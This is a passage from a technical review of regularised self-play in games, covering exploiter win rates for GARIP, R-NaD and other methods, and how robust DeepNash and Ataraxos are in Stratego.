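At an equilibrium, the policy and its average coincide, so the pull disappears and causes no lasting bias. Savcı proves that the latest policy converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium that uses every action. Convergence from any starting point is only a conjecture for small $\beta$. With a large $\beta$, the policy and its average can coincide too early, and exploitability then stops falling at around 0.1.

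Savcı also trained neural networks in four board games, then trained a new exploiter against each frozen policy. Self-play ran for 1,000 updates, or 10,000 in Hex, and the exploiter trained for 400. The table gives the exploiter's average win rate over eight seeds.

| Game | GARIP | R-NaD | Fixed reference | Plain self-play | Fictitious self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 43% | 44% | 76% | 79% | 86% |
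| Othello | 55% | 67% | 92% | 94% | 86% |
| Animal Shogi | 43% | 52% | 87% | 25% | 58% |
| Hex | 92% | 89% | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Moving references helped a great deal in Connect Four and Othello. In 11-by-11 Hex, no method produced a robust policy. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, plain self-play produced the policy that was hardest to exploit, which also won 59% of games against GARIP's policy and 67% against R-NaD's.

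Savcı explains the exception by arguing that self-play does not cycle in Animal Shogi, so regularisation only holds the learner back. The exploiter's win rate against plain self-play fell during training from 52% to 35% and then 28%, while in Connect Four it stayed high. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it independently, because falling exploitability is also what it is meant to explain. A policy could also stay exploitable because it learns slowly, without cycling.

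Savcı's poor results with a fixed reference contrast with those of Rudolph and colleagues, who found magnetic mirror descent better than R-NaD. The strength of the penalty may explain part of the difference. Savcı's standard value was 0.5, well above the range that worked best for Rudolph and colleagues, and a strong penalty for departing from a fixed uniform policy keeps play close to random. The games also differ, since players see the whole board in all four of Savcı's.

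Moving references can also fail if they lag too far behind the learner. In a separate coin-collecting game, R-NaD's policies became exploitable in 25% of runs when the reference changed every 200 updates, and in 55% when it changed every 800. GARIP had no such failures at its standard averaging rate but failed in 75% of runs at the slowest rate. Across all settings tested, the two methods' failure rates were statistically indistinguishable. These results come from a single-author preprint. The exploiters trained for less time than most of their victims, so the win rates are lower bounds.

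### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, and a player learns the rank of an enemy piece mainly by fighting it. A good player has to bluff and vary the starting arrangement, so circling between strategies during self-play would be a serious problem.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in April 2022 and placed third in the site's rankings. It also won at least 97% of games against each of eight existing programs. During development, former world champion Vincent de Boer looked for weaknesses in successive versions, and the team used his findings to improve the program. One weakness was that the network gave every legal move some probability, which led to rare blunders. An opponent could shuffle pieces safely until one happened. The team reduced the problem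 by training the network to drop moves with a probability below 3%.

Three years later, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presented a stronger program, Ataraxos. It argues that DeepNash's opponents on Gravon were far below the top level and did not know that they faced a program or that its strategy was fixed. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. This criticism comes from the makers of a rival program, but the gap in the evidence is real, because opponents on Gravon had little reason to search for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

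Ataraxos also learns by self-play without a population. Its penalty pulls the policy towards random legal moves, and both the penalty and the size of the updates shrink during training. When the team weakened the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play then became too predictable and was often easy to exploit. During a game, a second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program simulates possible continuations, then updates its policy for the current move with one step of magnetic mirror descent. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with the team's estimate of $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

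The main test was 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, and paid him $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee. He won one game, lost 15 and drew four. In Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side, he played 50 games against the network without search, and won 21, lost 26 and drew three. He then played 50 games against the network with search, which chose its starting arrangements in the same way. He won 14, lost 31 and drew five.

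These matches are better evidence of robustness than DeepNash's, because a strong player had the chance and a reason to look for weaknesses. But neither team reports testing its program against an exploiter trained to beat it. Human play is a weak substitute, since years of it did not reveal KataGo's cyclic weakness, and Niemeijer had only 20 games. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so the original program cannot be tested again. The code for Ataraxos is public, so other researchers could train an attacker against it.

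Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a real-time strategy game that also has hidden information. They used plain policy-gradient self-play for seven days on four GPUs. The agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. This shows that an agent can become very strong without a population but, like the earlier result, does not show how much a trained exploiter could win against it.

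### Positions that the theory does not cover

The convergence proofs assume that the action probabilities in each situation can be adjusted separately and that the value of every action is known accurately. A neural network estimates those values from the games it plays, and the regularisation penalty can't correct its estimates for positions that self-play never reaches. The learner may therefore stop cycling but settle on a policy that still loses badly in unfamiliar positions.

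A bonus for randomness widens the range of positions that training covers. If it raised the probability of each unusual move from 1% to 3%, self-play would follow a line of five such moves 243 times as often, but still only about once in 41 million games. Developers also usually weaken the bonus as training proceeds, and DeepNash finally removed unlikely moves.

An experiment with Ataraxos suggests that errors of judgement matter even in a well-regularised program. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that kept the search close to the trained network, the program's Elo rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 of the network without search. They attribute the drop to the search overfitting to peculiarities of the network that did not carry over to other opponents.

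Exact exploitability would reveal weaknesses caused by either incomplete convergence or misjudged positions, but researchers can compute it only in games far smaller than Stratego or Go. Even in those games, it is a single number that doesn't separate the two causes.
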